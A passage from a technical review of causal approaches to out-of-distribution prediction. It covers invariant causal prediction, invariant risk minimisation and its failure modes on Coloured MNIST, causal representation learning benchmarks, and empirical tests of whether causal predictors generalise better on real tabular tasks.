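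According to Gu and colleagues, the problem remains hard even if the goal is good predictions rather than the exact subset, unless P = NP. In ordinary regression, by contrast, fast methods for choosing a small set of predictors predict reasonably well even if they select the wrong variables. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a fast method that penalises the weight on each feature according to how much including it can make predictions vary between environments. The method examines only small subsets to limit computation. They prove that a large enough penalty recovers the causal coefficients if the relationships among the variables are simple enough.

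### Invariant in training, unstable at deployment

Even with unlimited data and computing power, ICP can use only the changes that occurred in training. Suppose only $X_1$ shifts between the training environments in the four-feature model. A subset blocks the path $s \to X_1 \to Y$ exactly when it contains $X_1$, so eight of the 16 subsets pass, and their intersection is $\{1\}$.

This output correctly identifies a cause, since $X_1$ is a parent of the target, but predictions from it get worse when $X_2$ shifts. The best predictor from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself, with error $X_2 + N_Y$. Its risk rises from 2 in training to $2 + t^2$ after $X_2$ shifts by $t$. The table compares $\{X_1\}$ with three of the other subsets that passed.

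| Feature set | Risk in training | $X_2$ shifts by 3 | $X_3$ shifts by 3 | $X_4$ shifts by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1\}$, the ICP output | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| $\{1,2\}$, the parents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{1,2,4\}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| $\{1,2,3,4\}$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Choosing the kept subset with the lowest training risk gives the full set $\{1,2,3,4\}$, which ordinary training would also use and which is vulnerable to shifts in either symptom. The set of parents is also one of the eight kept subsets, but invariance can't single it out because all eight are equally invariant in the training environments.

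A second training environment in which $X_2$ shifts would leave four subsets, whose intersection is $\{1,2\}$. Getting this result therefore requires a new kind of change rather than more data from the same environments. Kostin and colleagues think the available training environments usually don't identify the invariant set. The kept subsets can still serve as the candidates for their procedure, described earlier, which uses a few labelled examples from the new environment to choose between predictors.

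### Guarantees under partial knowledge

Without such examples, we can ask how high the risk could be under any model that fits the training data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, answer this for linear models with additive shifts and possible hidden common causes. In these models, the training environments determine the causal coefficients only in the directions in which the features shifted. For the remaining directions, Kostin and colleagues assume a limit on the overall size of the coefficients, then take the worst case over both the permitted shifts and the coefficients that fit the data.

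Take just $X_1$ and $X_2$ from the four-feature model as the features, and suppose again that only $X_1$ shifted in training. The causal coefficient of $X_1$ must be 1. In training, $Y$ also rises by 1 for each unit of $X_2$, but a hidden common cause could be responsible for some or all of that. Suppose the assumed limit allows a causal coefficient of $X_2$ anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. For the predictor $X_1 + bX_2$ with $b \ge 0$ and shifts in $X_2$ of size up to $t$, the formula from Kostin, Gnecco and Yang gives a worst-case risk of

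$$t^2(1+b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

The first term is the added risk when the true coefficient is $-1$, so the prediction and the target move in opposite directions. The best choice of $b$ is $(1-t^2)/(1+t^2)$ when $t$ is below 1, and 0 for larger shifts. For $t = \tfrac12$ this gives $b = 0.6$. For $t = 3$, leaving $X_2$ out guarantees a risk of at most 11, compared with 37 for $b = 1$. Under these assumptions, the cautious predictor from $\{1\}$ is the best available. If we knew that $X_2$ was a cause and had no hidden common cause with the target, $b = 1$ would guarantee a risk of 1.

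Leaving out $X_2$ limits the error but doesn't eliminate it, because $X_2$ may still affect the target. The guarantee also depends on the assumed limit on the coefficients, and that limit can't be determined from the data.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang tested their method on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most correlated with it, training on unmodified cells and on cells with one of those three switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and DRIG did best. Both protect against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. When some test cells had a different gene switched off, both did worse than least squares. Their method did best in that case, and its lead grew with the share of such cells.

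In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) instead assume that we know both the causal graph, including which variables share hidden causes, and which mechanisms might differ between each training environment and deployment. They then compute the highest error rate a given classifier could have in any SCM compatible with this knowledge and the training data.

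The computation is possible because variables with finitely many values allow only finitely many functions. A yes-or-no target with one yes-or-no parent has four possible functions: always no, always yes, copy the parent, or reverse it. Random noise determines which function applies, so the only unknowns are the functions' probabilities. If a mechanism doesn't shift, these probabilities must be the same in both environments, and the model must also reproduce the training data. Maximising the error under these constraints gives a bound that no valid method could lower without more information. With ten such parents there are $2^{1024}$ possible functions, so for larger problems Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks.

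In one example, a classifier uses the target's causes together with a variable that shares a hidden cause with the target. It errs 1% and 4% of the time in the two training environments, but the search found a compatible environment where it errs 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only the causes errs 20% of the time in every environment. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error, about 5%, copies an effect of the target whose mechanism cannot shift. Training error alone would not have revealed these differences in worst-case error.

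### Recovering the whole graph

Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that data from a base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to determine the causal graph itself, regardless of the number of variables or the shape of their relationships.

The proof uses the slope of the log probability density with respect to each variable. We subtract the slope in each of the two auxiliary environments from the slope in the base environment, then divide one difference by the other. For a variable with no children, everything that depends on the structural equation cancels, so this ratio depends only on the variable's own noise and is independent of the other variables. If the variable has children, the ratio also depends on its children's noise.

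Suppose exposure in the running model has variance 1 in the base environment and 2 and 4 in the other two, and the severity noise has variances 1, 4 and 2 in the same order. The ratio for severity is then 1.5 everywhere, while the ratio for exposure is $\tfrac23$ where severity equals exposure and 1.5 where exposure is zero. Because only the ratio for severity is constant, severity must come last in the causal order.

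The theorem needs strong assumptions. The graph must be acyclic, with no hidden common causes and no selection of the data. The structural equations must be the same in every environment, and the measured variables must determine all the noise values. The distributions must satisfy a form of faithfulness. The noise of every variable must also change between environments, in sufficiently different ways.

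This last condition applies to the target too, whereas ICP requires the target's noise distribution to stay the same. In the example with exposure and severity, ICP would reject both $\{\}$ and $\{X_1\}$ and output nothing. Conversely, the yeast study deliberately excluded the interventions on the target that the new theorem would need. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data when some noise terms haven't changed, but they leave open how much of the graph one can recover in that case. They have tested their algorithm only on synthetic data.

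In the four-feature model, knowing the graph would let us identify the parents. We still couldn't tell whether the symptom $X_4$ is safe to use, because that depends on whether its mechanism changes at deployment, and a graph learned from the training environments doesn't contain that information.

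## What if the causes are not measured and must be learned from raw data such as images?

Methods such as ICP choose among measured variables, like exposure and fever. A photograph of a cow supplies only pixels, and the pixel at a given position might show sky in one picture and an ear in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation happens between the objects photographed, not between pixels, so the causal parents of the label aren't in the data.

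The usual model of such data has two stages. Latent variables, which nobody measures, follow an SCM. A mixing function $f$ then turns them into the observation:

$$X = f(Z_c, Z_e).$$

Here $Z_c$ denotes the latent features whose relationship to the target is stable, such as the animal's shape, and $Z_e$ denotes those whose relationship to the target varies, such as the background.

A method that selects features fails even under very simple mixing. Suppose a device in the running model reports only the sum and difference of exposure and fever, $A = X_1 + X_2$ and $B = X_1 - X_2$, and the mechanisms of both exposure and fever shift. Then, in general, none of the four subsets of $\{A, B\}$ is invariant, so ICP outputs nothing. But $(A+B)/2$ equals exposure, which predicts severity equally well in every environment.

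We therefore replace the set of parents with a function of the whole observation, a representation $\Phi(X)$. Under squared error, we want $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ to be the same in every environment $e$ where the value $h$ occurs.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for such a representation. It splits the predictor into the representation $\Phi$ and a final step $w$, the "classifier", and solves

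$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The constraint means that if we kept $\Phi$ and retrained only the classifier in any one environment, we could not improve on $w$.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the original version of the running model, where $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have the same variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments. The table gives the least-squares coefficients.

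| Features | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| exposure | $1$ | $1$ |
| fever | $\tfrac{20}{21}$ | $\tfrac{40}{41}$ |
| exposure and fever | $\tfrac1{11}$ and $\tfrac{10}{11}$ | $\tfrac1{21}$ and $\tfrac{20}{21}$ |

Only the regression on exposure alone keeps the same nonzero coefficient across environments. Using no features is also invariant but has twice the risk, so IRM selects exposure. ICP would reject exposure because the variance of the target's noise changes. Minimising the larger of the two training risks also fails, because it gives the coefficients for $\sigma^2 = 20$, which put nearly all the weight on fever.

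The constrained problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and the classifier is just multiplication by $w = 1$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \Big( \tfrac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big].$$

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not lower the risk. For squared error, the derivative equals $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\Phi]$. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

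For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the example, the derivative is zero when

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] = b^2.$$

In a single environment, many predictors satisfy this equation. But the left side is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and the right side doesn't depend on it, so both sides must be zero if the equation holds for two different variances. Then $b = 0$, and $a$ is either 0 or 1. This leaves the predictors $0$ and $X_1$, of which $X_1$ has the lower risk. The ERM solution, $\tfrac1{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, gives a derivative of $0.59$ in one environment and $-0.59$ in the other. These derivatives cancel in the total risk that ERM minimizes, but IRMv1 penalizes them because it squares each one before summing.

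### How many environments the linear theorem needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems. The target is $Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and is independent of $Z_1$. The $d$ observed features are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other latent variables $Z_2$, and a linear function of these features can recover $Z_1$. $Z_2$ can depend on $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way.

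Suppose that $\Phi$ is linear with rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the features. If it gives an invariant predictor across more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, the predictor is invariant across all environments. The training environments must be in "linear general position", a condition that excludes redundant ones, such as random halves of the same dataset. The theorem doesn't require normal noise, a causal graph or any particular type of intervention.

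For an image with 10,000 pixels and a representation of rank 1, the theorem requires more than 19,999 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and two environments were enough in the three-variable example, where it requires more than three. They also ran simulations with 20 features, ten of them causal, and only three training environments. For a representation that keeps ten combinations of features, the theorem would require more than 12. IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight versions of the simulation, including those with mixed features or a hidden common cause. Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a similar guarantee for nonlinear problems without success.

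### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images with an artificial dataset, Coloured MNIST, which they made by colouring the handwritten digits of the standard MNIST collection. Let $D$ be 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The label $Y$ and the colour $C$ follow

$$Y := D \oplus N_Y, \qquad C := Y \oplus N_C^e,$$

where $\oplus$ means that the value flips when the noise is 1. The label flips with probability 0.25 in every environment. The colour flips with probability 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. If $C = 1$ the digit is red, and otherwise it is green. The network has to predict $Y$ from the coloured image.

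The causal graph is $D \to Y \to C$, the same chain as in the running model, with the digit in place of exposure and the colour in place of fever. Only the colour's mechanism shifts between environments. The digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every environment, while the colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. When the digit and colour disagree in training, the colour is more often correct, so the most accurate rule for the training data ignores the digit.

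| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM comes close to the accuracy of a classifier given no colour information, but the comparison with ERM favours IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. In their own version of the experiment, with squared error and labels coded as $1$ and $-1$, IRMv1 typically did much better than ERM. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, the resulting predictor had a higher test loss than predicting 0 for every image.

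### A penalty that unstable predictors can satisfy

Kamath and colleagues also show that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They replace the image with two numbers, $X_1$ for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour. The label and both numbers are each $1$ or $-1$. The digit now disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The colour disagrees with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

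Consider predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically. Let $a$ be the prediction when digit and colour both point to $Y = 1$, and $b$ the prediction when the digit points to $Y = 1$ and the colour to $Y = -1$. The penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

With two values of $\beta$, four solutions remain. One predicts 0, and another predicts $0.8X_1$, which is the solution we want. The other two use colour, and one of them has the lowest training risk of the four.

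| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| digit only, $0.8X_1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Strengthening the penalty therefore makes the predictor rely on colour more than ERM does. Adding environments can't eliminate the false solutions because the equation is linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values satisfies it at every value, including the test value. In the test environment, when digit and colour agree, the average label is 0 but the predictor gives 0.96 or $-0.96$. When they disagree and the digit points to 1, the average label is 0.98 but the predictor gives 0.29. The penalty checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would help, and here it would not, because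 these two errors offset each other. The original IRM objective, which allows any function $w$, would reject this predictor.

Adding training environments helps only if it changes which solution has the lowest training risk. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 predicts from the digit if the average $\beta$ in training lies between 0.29 and 0.71, a range in which colour only weakly predicts the label.

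When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse, but without the advantage it had in the original experiment.

Finite samples cause a further problem. When the digit error rate is 0.25 in all three environments and the colour flip rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an infinitely strong penalty selects the predictor that uses the digit. Kamath and colleagues changed these six probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate the random error in a real dataset, and the only predictor that still satisfied all the constraints was the one that always predicts 0. In practice, $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to keep a useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

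### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that the original objective can fail too. In the paper's model, the label generates two groups of normally distributed features, called stable and environmental. Given the label, the average of the stable features is the same in every environment, while the average of the environmental features varies. An image is a function of both groups, and one could in principle recover them from it.

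Suppose the background has two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1 given the label. In one country, their averages are $(1, 2)$ for cows and $(-1, -2)$ for camels. In another, they are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$. Neither feature has a stable relationship with the label. But their sum averages 3 for cows and $-3$ for camels in both countries, always with variance 2, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint.

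It also scores better than the stable predictor on IRM's objective. If the animal's shape gives one feature with averages $\pm1$ and variance 1, and the two animals are equally common, a classifier that uses only shape is right 84% of the time. A classifier that uses the sum of the background features is right 98% of the time in both training countries, but only 2% of the time in a third country where those features average $(-1, -2)$ for cows and $(1, 2)$ for camels.

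A third training country with averages of $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ would rule out the sum. More generally, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the mixing is linear, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best stable predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features always looks stable and lowers the training risk. Backgrounds in photographs can almost certainly vary in more ways than there are labelled environments.

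The requirement can be much weaker when the features take only finitely many values. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are also analytic functions of the quantities that vary, such as $\beta$, almost any two training environments determine every truly invariant predictor. An analytic function's behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough.

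For nonlinear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but is not. They draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of environmental features in the training data, wide enough to contain nearly all of the cluster. Inside these balls the predictor uses only the stable features, but elsewhere it behaves like ERM and uses all the features.

When there are many environmental features, almost no training examples fall outside the balls. With 1,000 such features and one choice of radius, the fraction outside is at most about 3 in $10^{14}$. The IRMv1 penalty is proportional to the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. But if a new environment is far enough from all the training ones, nearly all of its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM. If the relationship between the environmental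 features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

This proves that the objective can't distinguish the two predictors on any realistic amount of data, but not that training a network would produce the bad one, which has an unusual shape. Whether training avoids it depends on the network and the optimiser, which IRM's theory doesn't cover.

### When shape alone determines the label

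In Coloured MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped, so the colour contains information about the label that the digit does not. Most labelled datasets lack this property. Ahuja and colleagues show that IRM's constraint excludes almost nothing when shape alone determines the label, as in their cow and camel example.

In that example, a classifier that also used the background made no training errors, so it is optimal in every training environment and satisfies the constraint. Adding any number of environments with the same possible shapes and backgrounds will not change that. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ERM and IRM succeed if every combination of feature values at deployment also occurred in training. Both fail if the background can take new values.

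Ahuja and colleagues address this by adding an information bottleneck, which favors predictors that retain as little information about the input as possible. If background matches shape 90% of the time, shape alone contains 1 bit of information and the pair contains 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck favors shape alone over the pair. Background alone also contains 1 bit, but predicting from it would cause errors. In practice, they add a term proportional to the variance of the predictor's output to the IRMv1 objective.

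The bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on whether two independent stable features differ, with some labels flipped at random, and an unstable effect of the label predicts the label more accurately than those features do. The two stable features contain 2 bits and the effect only 1, so a bottleneck alone would select the effect.

Ahuja and colleagues tested both penalties, separately and together. Terra Incognita is the set of camera-trap images from the first section, and COCO is an image-classification dataset from earlier work by others.

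| Test accuracy | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, noisy labels | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, digit determines label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Coloured MNIST match the theory. IRM's penalty matters when the labels are noisy, and the bottleneck matters when the digit determines the label. On the other two datasets, the bottleneck did best without IRM's penalty. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two when nobody knows which situation applies, but on COCO the combination scored 6.6 points lower than the bottleneck alone.

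Penalties can also make a representation discard too much. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that to work in every environment, a representation must keep all the information in the image about its causal features. Methods that force representations to look alike across environments may lose some of that information. They think this helps explain why such methods often fail to beat ERM, and why averaging several independently trained models, which tends to preserve more of the information, often succeeds.

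### Recovering the latent variables themselves

IRM aims only to learn a representation that predicts the target stably. Causal representation learning aims to recover the latent causal variables themselves, and sometimes the graph that connects them. Most of its theory is about identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data would determine the latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as their order and units.

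Data from a single environment are not enough without strong assumptions. Suppose that two latent variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and standard normal, and that a sensor records a linear mixture of them. The variables

$$U = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad V = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and standard normal, so the data can't show which pair is the real one. Now suppose that an intervention raises the variance of $Z_1$ to 4. Then $U$ and $V$ both become more variable, and their covariance rises from 0 to 1.5. If we know that the intervention changed only one mechanism, $U$ and $V$ can't be the causal variables.

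The pair $Z_1$ and $Z_1 + Z_2$ also fits, with the first variable as a cause of the second. Researchers therefore add assumptions about the mixing, the mechanisms and the interventions, and they can usually relax one only by strengthening another. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews the main combinations. Some results allow nonlinear mixing but require linear latent mechanisms with normally distributed noise and interventions on one variable at a time. Others allow almost any latent mechanism if the mixing is smooth and invertible, though some ambiguity may remain. Results for interventions on several unknown variables at once assume linear mixing. Other results use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, with all the other noise held fixed. Such pairs are rarely available outside a simulator.

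Many of the guarantees require a separate intervention on every latent variable. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), interventions that affect several variables at once could in principle require fewer environments than there are latent variables. But they are harder to analyse because they don't produce the simple algebraic pattern in the data that an intervention on one variable does. The paper also notes that theory about finite samples is less developed. For one linear setting without measurement noise, an earlier result guarantees an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ observations, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

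### A test with real light

Researchers have tested most of these methods on data simulated to satisfy the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical device, a small tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. A computer sets the five latent variables, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so their true values are known. An ordinary network trained with these values could recover all five variables from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

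One of the methods Gamella and colleagues tested assumes a linear latent SCM, nonlinear mixing and an intervention on each variable. They satisfied its assumptions about the latent variables and gave it 60,000 images from six environments. They also gave it noise-free images from a simulator of the same tunnel.

| | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between recovered and true variables | 0.89 | 0.29 |
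| Errors in the recovered graph | 2.0 | 7.6 |

A graph of five variables has at most ten arrows, so the graphs learned from real images were nearly useless, and they varied greatly across five runs of the method. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise from the flickering light and the camera, since the method assumes the latent variables determine the image exactly.

A second method compares different sets of measurements that share some latent variables. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even when one set included a sensor reading that matched one of the angles almost perfectly. None of the methods consistently recovered the latent variables, and most failed on the simulated images too.

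The high correlation on simulated images may be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examines the scores researchers use to measure recovery and finds that each fails in at least one common situation. If the latent variables are correlated with one another, the correlation score can reach 0.97 for a representation that hasn't separated them. The tunnel's latent variables came from an SCM in which some affect others, so this could have inflated the 0.89, but it can't explain the 0.29.

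The tunnel tests only the assumptions about mixing. The computer also generated the causal relationships among the five inputs, so the experiment does not test whether real latent variables follow the SCMs that these methods assume. Gamella and colleagues add that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere, but that methods that fail in such a simple system will probably fail in more complicated ones.

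### Choosing which invariance to look for

Recent work also questions whether IRM's condition is the right one for every problem. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three conditions on a representation, each suited to a different causal structure:

- the representation is independent of the environment once we know the target, which suits features that the target causes;
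- the target is independent of the environment once we know the representation, which is a slightly stronger version of IRM's condition and suits features that cause the target;
- the representation has the same distribution in every environment, which they assign to a structure where a hidden common cause affects both the target and some of the features.

The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the condition it violates least. On simulated data from published causal networks, the method identified the correct structure in 75 to 95% of runs.

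On Coloured MNIST, Behnam and Wang's method reached 45.2% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. All three are below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong condition. That can't be the full explanation. Only the colour's mechanism changes, so digit and label have the same joint distribution in every environment, and the digit therefore satisfies all three conditions. The difference between IRM's 21.3% here and its 66.9% in the original experiment more likely comes from how the two teams trained and tuned the networks.

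Behnam and Wang also tried the method on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Whichever style they held out, a statistical test rejected all three conditions, so the method could only choose the least bad one. With a fixed pretrained network, its average accuracy on PACS and two similar datasets was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, though they tuned the penalty using the held-out data. When they trained the whole network and held out the photographs, the method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

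## Do predictors built on causes generalise better on real data?

In the main direct test, predictors built on causes did not generalise better. For each of 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, trained some predictors on the likely causes of the target and others on every available feature, then tested both in a new environment. In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy, up to statistical error, in both the training environments and the new one.

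### Sorting features by causal role

Most of the tasks use records about people, for example to predict whether someone is unemployed, votes, has diabetes or dies in hospital. Nobody knows the true causal graph behind such records. Nastl and Hardt therefore used published research and a medical practitioner's advice to sort the features into groups:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
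- An arguably causal feature plausibly affects the target, even if the target may also affect it. This group includes all the causal features.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target and not a cause of it.

In the diabetes task, the environments are groups of people of different races. The causal features include education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes have a reason to change their habits and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

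The table gives the number of features in each group for six of the tasks. Nastl and Hardt identified anti-causal features in only five of the 16 tasks.

| Task | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

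For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, as well as several kinds of neural network and methods designed to be robust to shift. Where a task had enough training environments, they also trained five causal methods, including IRM and its information-bottleneck version. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

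### What the 16 tasks showed

The arguably causal features did at least as well as the smaller causal group in every task. In seven tasks, models trained on the causal features did little more than predict the most common label for everyone.

Causal predictors also lost significantly more accuracy between environments than predictors with all features in seven tasks. They lost less only for hospital mortality, because the model there predicted the most common label.

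Used alone, effects of the target predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. An effect that is useless alone can be informative when combined with other features, as when a fever reading needs to be adjusted for the weather.

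Reddy and colleagues used the same feature groups for eight of the tasks, and their results give a rough idea of the average gaps. The table shows their May 2025 figures. Each cell gives accuracy in the training environments, then in the new one. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, and VREx penalises differences in risk between training environments.

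| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9%, 69.6% | 83.8%, 73.5% | 78.4%, 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |
| VREx | 54.4%, 56.6% | 62.3%, 63.5% | 59.7%, 63.1% |

With XGBoost, accuracy in the new environment was 7 points higher using all features than using only the causal ones, but only 0.3 points higher than using the arguably causal ones. Three of the five methods did slightly better there with the arguably causal features than with all features. These results are averages over five random choices of settings, without tuning, so small differences mean little, and IRM and VREx could be far from their best. Nastl and Hardt did tune their causal methods, but these did not improve on a standard model trained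 on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments.

The large gap is therefore between the short list of near-certain causes and everything else. This limits how well the study tests the theory. Invariance is guaranteed only when conditioning on all of the target's parents, and the causal list for diabetes leaves out obesity. If diabetes also affects obesity, the two form a cycle that includes the target, which the theorem does not allow. The longer list is more likely to contain all the measured parents, but it may also contain effects of the target.

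### Checking the labels

Because Nastl and Hardt had probably misclassified some features, they trained another 468,000 models to check whether this affected the result. They removed each causal feature in turn and, separately, added other features one at a time to the arguably causal group. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none of these beat the full set in the new environment. This is good evidence that a single misclassified feature doesn't explain the finding, but weaker evidence about several at once, since the 25 features in the diabetes task have about 34 million subsets.

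The one exception was the task of predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. The model was more accurate in the new environment without data on which skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though the skill is clearly a cause of the answer. This may be because a skill can be hard for one group of pupils and easy for another, so the mechanism that determines the target differs between groups.

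Algorithms that search for causes did not help either. ICP returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. PC, another standard algorithm, infers causal arrows from conditional independences and returned causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, the causes it returned included the number of weeks the person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of being unemployed.

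Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, though they don't think they have refuted the theory itself. They also conclude that those who recommend causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods work. They point out that social scientists seldom expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

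They offer a partial explanation for the success of the full models. If every environment is a reweighted version of the others, they write, then the most accurate classifier in one is the most accurate in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but it can fail when the weights also depend on the target. In the earlier example of the hospital and the clinic, raising the prevalence of the disease from 10% to 50% would raise the probability of disease given the symptom from 47% to 89%, so the most accurate label for a patient with the symptom would change from "healthy" to "ill".

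### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined income, public health coverage and voting, three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relationship with the target differed between environments. Several features they had classed as causal had some of the least stable relationships, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for public health coverage. For many features outside both causal groups, the relationship hardly changed.

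This explains why the full models did well, since they could use stable features that the causal models lacked. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the unstable features were either misclassified or affected by hidden common causes. But the instability could also arise because a shift in one cause changed the relationship between another cause and the target while the target's mechanism stayed the same, as in the four-feature model. The target's mechanism could also differ between environments, as the class-size example suggests.

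Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which causal selection wins. They generate the target as

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \varepsilon,$$

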